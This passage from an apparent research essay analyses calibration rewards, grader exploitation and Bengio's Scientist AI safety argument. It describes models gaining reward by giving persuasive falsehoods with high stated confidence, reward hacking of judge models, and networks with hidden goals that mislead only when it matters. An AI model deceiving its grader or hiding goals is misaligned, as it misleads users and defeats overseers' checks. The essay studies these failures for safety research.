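A developer who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion. Here the true probability is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that when several unreliable judges assess the same claim, adding another can't worsen the expected Brier or log score of the combined verdict, provided each judge's accuracy is known and their errors are independent. This holds even if the added judge is usually wrong. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. If a judge with 70% accuracy labels it true,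 the probability rises to 70%. If a judge with 30% accuracy then labels it false, the probability rises to about 84%, as it would if a second judge with 70% accuracy had labeled it true.

These corrections assume fixed error rates, but training can change those rates by changing what the model writes. Suppose the model can replace its 50% answer with a persuasive falsehood that the grader accepts 90% of the time.

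| Answer | Chance of being true | Chance of acceptance | Correctness-only reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest attempt | 50% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive falsehood | 0% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Deceiving the grader raises the model's reward by 0.30 under the correctness-only reward and by 0.45 under RLCR. In general, the RLCR reward is the square of the chance of acceptance, so deception gains more under RLCR whenever the chances of acceptance with and without deception add up to more than 1. The model also reports 90% confidence in the falsehood, which makes the falsehood more dangerous to a user.

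Tan and colleagues' guarantee against hacking doesn't cover this case. Their theorem is about how the reward depends on the verdict and the stated confidence, and it assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

If the grader is a human rater, the model's stated confidence becomes a forecast of the rater's approval. A model that gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but expects the rater to agree with it 90% of the time, does best by reporting 90%. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, RLHF led people to accept more wrong answers. Scoring confidence against those people's verdicts would have rewarded the model for becoming more confident in those answers.

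Software graders also have weaknesses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that reward models respond to irrelevant features such as length, and that models in training increasingly exploit the reward models' errors. Language models used as judges can be badly overconfident, change their verdict when the options appear in a different order, and accept a wrong answer because of a single token. The paper notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning partly because of reward hacking.

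*Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes calibrating the grader, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct, and keeping it calibrated as the model changes. Keeping it calibrated is difficult because training favours responses that the grader overrates. A grader that was calibrated on the model's responses before training can therefore be wrong about the ones the model learns to write.

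Fixing the answer before scoring the confidence helps somewhat, because the model can't then switch to an answer that is easier to defend. But the confidence is still a forecast of the grader's verdict rather than of whether the answer is correct.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues make the most developed argument for honest probabilities as a safety objective. They propose training a predictor to explain a fixed collection of records, without grading its answers. Their work builds on the earlier Scientist AI proposal and adds a formal safety argument.

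Every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, results of computations and proved statements. Almost everything else is a communication act, stored with its source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The record shows only that the company made the statement, so the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

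The design adds the truth of each claim as a hidden variable so that the predictor does not just imitate what people say. One hidden fact can explain why many independent sources report the same measurement, but if the only sources are advertisements, the seller's interests may explain them better. The predictor can then treat a flattering or deceptive text as evidence about its author instead of copying it.

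Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the data preparation but don't provide an algorithm that could sort a large body of text in this way. A false claim that the software labels as a fact would have much the same effect as a grader's mistake. But since the records are fixed before training, the predictor can't gain by choosing answers that exploit such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also rule out starting from an existing language model, though they say experiments with one could provide evidence about the approach.

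The predictor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world and might favour models with shorter descriptions. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner with that prior would have after seeing the data. Training minimizes a loss whose only minimum is this posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but it does not depend on what people will do with the answers.

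Developers may not use the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing the predictor's answers to calculate the loss, update the network or choose between saved versions of it. The predictor can still learn to forecast what its answers would cause, and developers can record the results of past answers as ordinary observations for a later training run. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue this research, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training an assistant to please amounts to training it to care about the consequences of its outputs.

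Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, a neutral training process should work the same way when we swap them everywhere. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry.

For example, suppose a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and announcing a higher chance of "up" makes "up" more likely. If positive and negative numbers are interchangeable, a symmetric predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

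### What the safety bound proves

The 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, claimed that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution. The later argument is about the imperfect predictors that training produces before it reaches that solution.

A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the chance of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the estimated increase reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if, even with this guardrail, its answers would together raise the chance of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor would typically have to underestimate the risk many times.

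Now sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

For instance, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because, within each band, the share of dangerous predictors starts at no more than R and training multiplies it by at most C, so the average over all the bands is at most C × R. The bound is uninformative if C × R is 1 or more.

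| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior doesn't favour one interchangeable future over another | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if a finite C exists |
| R is small | Argued informally, but not established for any specific harm |
| C is small | Argued from the lack of a training signal about consequences |
| With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
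| The predictor interprets factual statements as people intend | Assumed, with informal support |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Software can separate claims from facts well enough | Set as a requirement |

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users because its guardrail wrongly approves 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

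We can't assume the errors are independent, because a neural network uses the same parameters to answer many questions. One mistaken generalization, such as treating any warmly worded reply as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one in a thousand predictors in a band made that generalization, R would be at least 0.001 in that band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that are common among predictors with similar loss.

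Measuring R is also hard. A randomly initialized network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's, so sampling random networks reveals little about the low-loss bands, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The bound doesn't cover misuse by people, mistakes caused by too little data, deliberately manipulated training data, interactions between several predictors, or agents that developers build around a predictor.

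### Hidden goals and unreported knowledge

A common objection to the proposal is that training might accidentally create a network with its own goals, which answers nearly everything accurately and misleads people only when it matters. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the errors. A network with hidden goals would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, and training does not directly favour such a pattern.

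The loss may do little to discourage rare lies on safety questions, however. Suppose these questions make up 1% of the training weight and the network lies on one in a thousand of them. Even if each lie has the maximum Brier loss of 1, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a substantial weight, but the argument still depends mainly on dangerous patterns being rare.

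In an online forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that the data may fit several world models, each giving consistent but different answers to questions people can't check, and that a superintelligent system might choose among them without anyone noticing. A system at the exact optimum would have no such choice, because the posterior fixes each model's weight. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so the objection still applies in practice.

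A defender of the paper, replying to a critic, compared training methods along a spectrum. The first end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. The second is a system whose training score depends directly on its outputs, not on their effects. Training at the first end selects for the ability to change the world, so it seems much more likely to create a dangerous agent than training at the second. The critic agreed that the proposal moved in a good direction, but thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems, and that its safeguards would fail at superhuman levels of ability.

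Another commenter pointed out that comparing methods at equal computing power may be misleading. If a less agentic method needs more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation might make agency more likely. The commenter knew of no way to calculate the net effect.

A predictor may also know things it doesn't report. Getting at this information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem by having the system state, in ordinary language, the hidden facts an answer relies on and give each a probability. These probabilities feed into the final answer, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion tends to increase the training loss. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety.

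That claim is easier to defend for the ideal posterior than for a trained network. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could contain beliefs it never expresses in words. If such beliefs led to harmful answers, the argument would again rely on coordinated errors being rare.

### Answers that change what they predict

Bengio and colleagues allow the predictor to account for the effects of its answers. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a particular probability, and separate software looks for a fixed point. If there are several, the software selects one using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm.

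Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a capable system might learn to exploit any rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers. Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the person asking will read it. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities, which removes the choice among answers but still allows the report to influence the outcome.

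If people narrow the set down to any smaller set and act on that, the resulting probability must still be in the original set, and every probability in the original set must result from some such narrowing. Heitzig proves that a smallest set meeting both conditions always exists. If the answer doesn't affect the event, this smallest set contains only the ordinary probability.

Suppose the answer to a simple probability question must be an interval. If people's responses to forecasts meet a mild condition, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. In the bank example, if the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast, repeated forecasts lead to 10%, so the answer is "10% to 20%". Readers can't learn from this interval that an announcement of 90% would also come true. A variant by Heitzig includes every fixed point, but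 its interval would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, which is much less useful.

Heitzig also notes that sets of probabilities are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule. A developer would therefore have to calculate the set from the predictor's ordinary estimates instead of rewarding the predictor for reporting it.

### What a predictor loses by not acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't act will fall behind one that can, because seeking out information is usually the best way to do science. It also argues that a system can't discover what causes what without making assumptions or intervening in the world. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easily available, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The predictor can also learn from other people's interventions when its records include their experiments.

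Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can still search databases, run simulations and propose experiments. Separate software chooses these actions by explicit rules, and the predictor receives the results as evidence. But they concede that rewarding the predictor itself for the results of its actions would bring back the pressure they want to avoid. If such rewards are necessary for the most advanced abilities, their safety argument won't apply to the most capable systems.

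A system that only answers questions can still recommend dangerous actions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. One commenter on the forum claimed that a system becomes an agent as soon as people act on its advice. The reply was that an ideal predictor gives the true answer, whatever people intend to do with it. If they decide to act differently, the outcome changes, whereas an agent with a goal would change its answer to get the same outcome. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that many people would use the answers very directly, for example by asking for a robot's control code and installing whatever they got. An ideal predictor may therefore be safer than an agent, but some of its accurate answers could still be dangerous to use.

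Developers may still want agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that the most influential systems will be autonomous because of economic pressure to reduce human oversight. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents and said a predictor could help in the short term by improving their guardrails.

### What training actually produces

An objective's optimum is the behaviour that gets the most reward, but training may never find it. This can make an exploitable objective look safe, as happened with the double Brier reward on one of Tan and colleagues' mathematics datasets. A model that explores better or trains longer might still find the exploit. Training can also produce a bad model from an objective with a good optimum, as it did with the Brier-log hybrid on the other mathematics dataset.

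Calibration training may partly teach models to report information they already have. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) hypothesizes that a pretrained model's internal states weakly signal whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this signal. After calibration training, these states varied more smoothly from low to high confidence, and the model gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence. If this explanation is right, honest confidence may be fairly easy to learn. But the result doesn't show whether a model would remain honest if it could get more reward by deceiving the grader.

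No published experiment seems to compare correctness, approval and proper scoring rewards under equal optimization pressure. Tan and colleagues trained the same models with correctness-only, Brier and log rewards, but they used no approval reward and checked answers against a key. A fairer test would train copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps, using graders that the model can fool. The researchers would keep an accurate answer key hidden from training and use it to measure how much of each copy's extra reward came from better answers.
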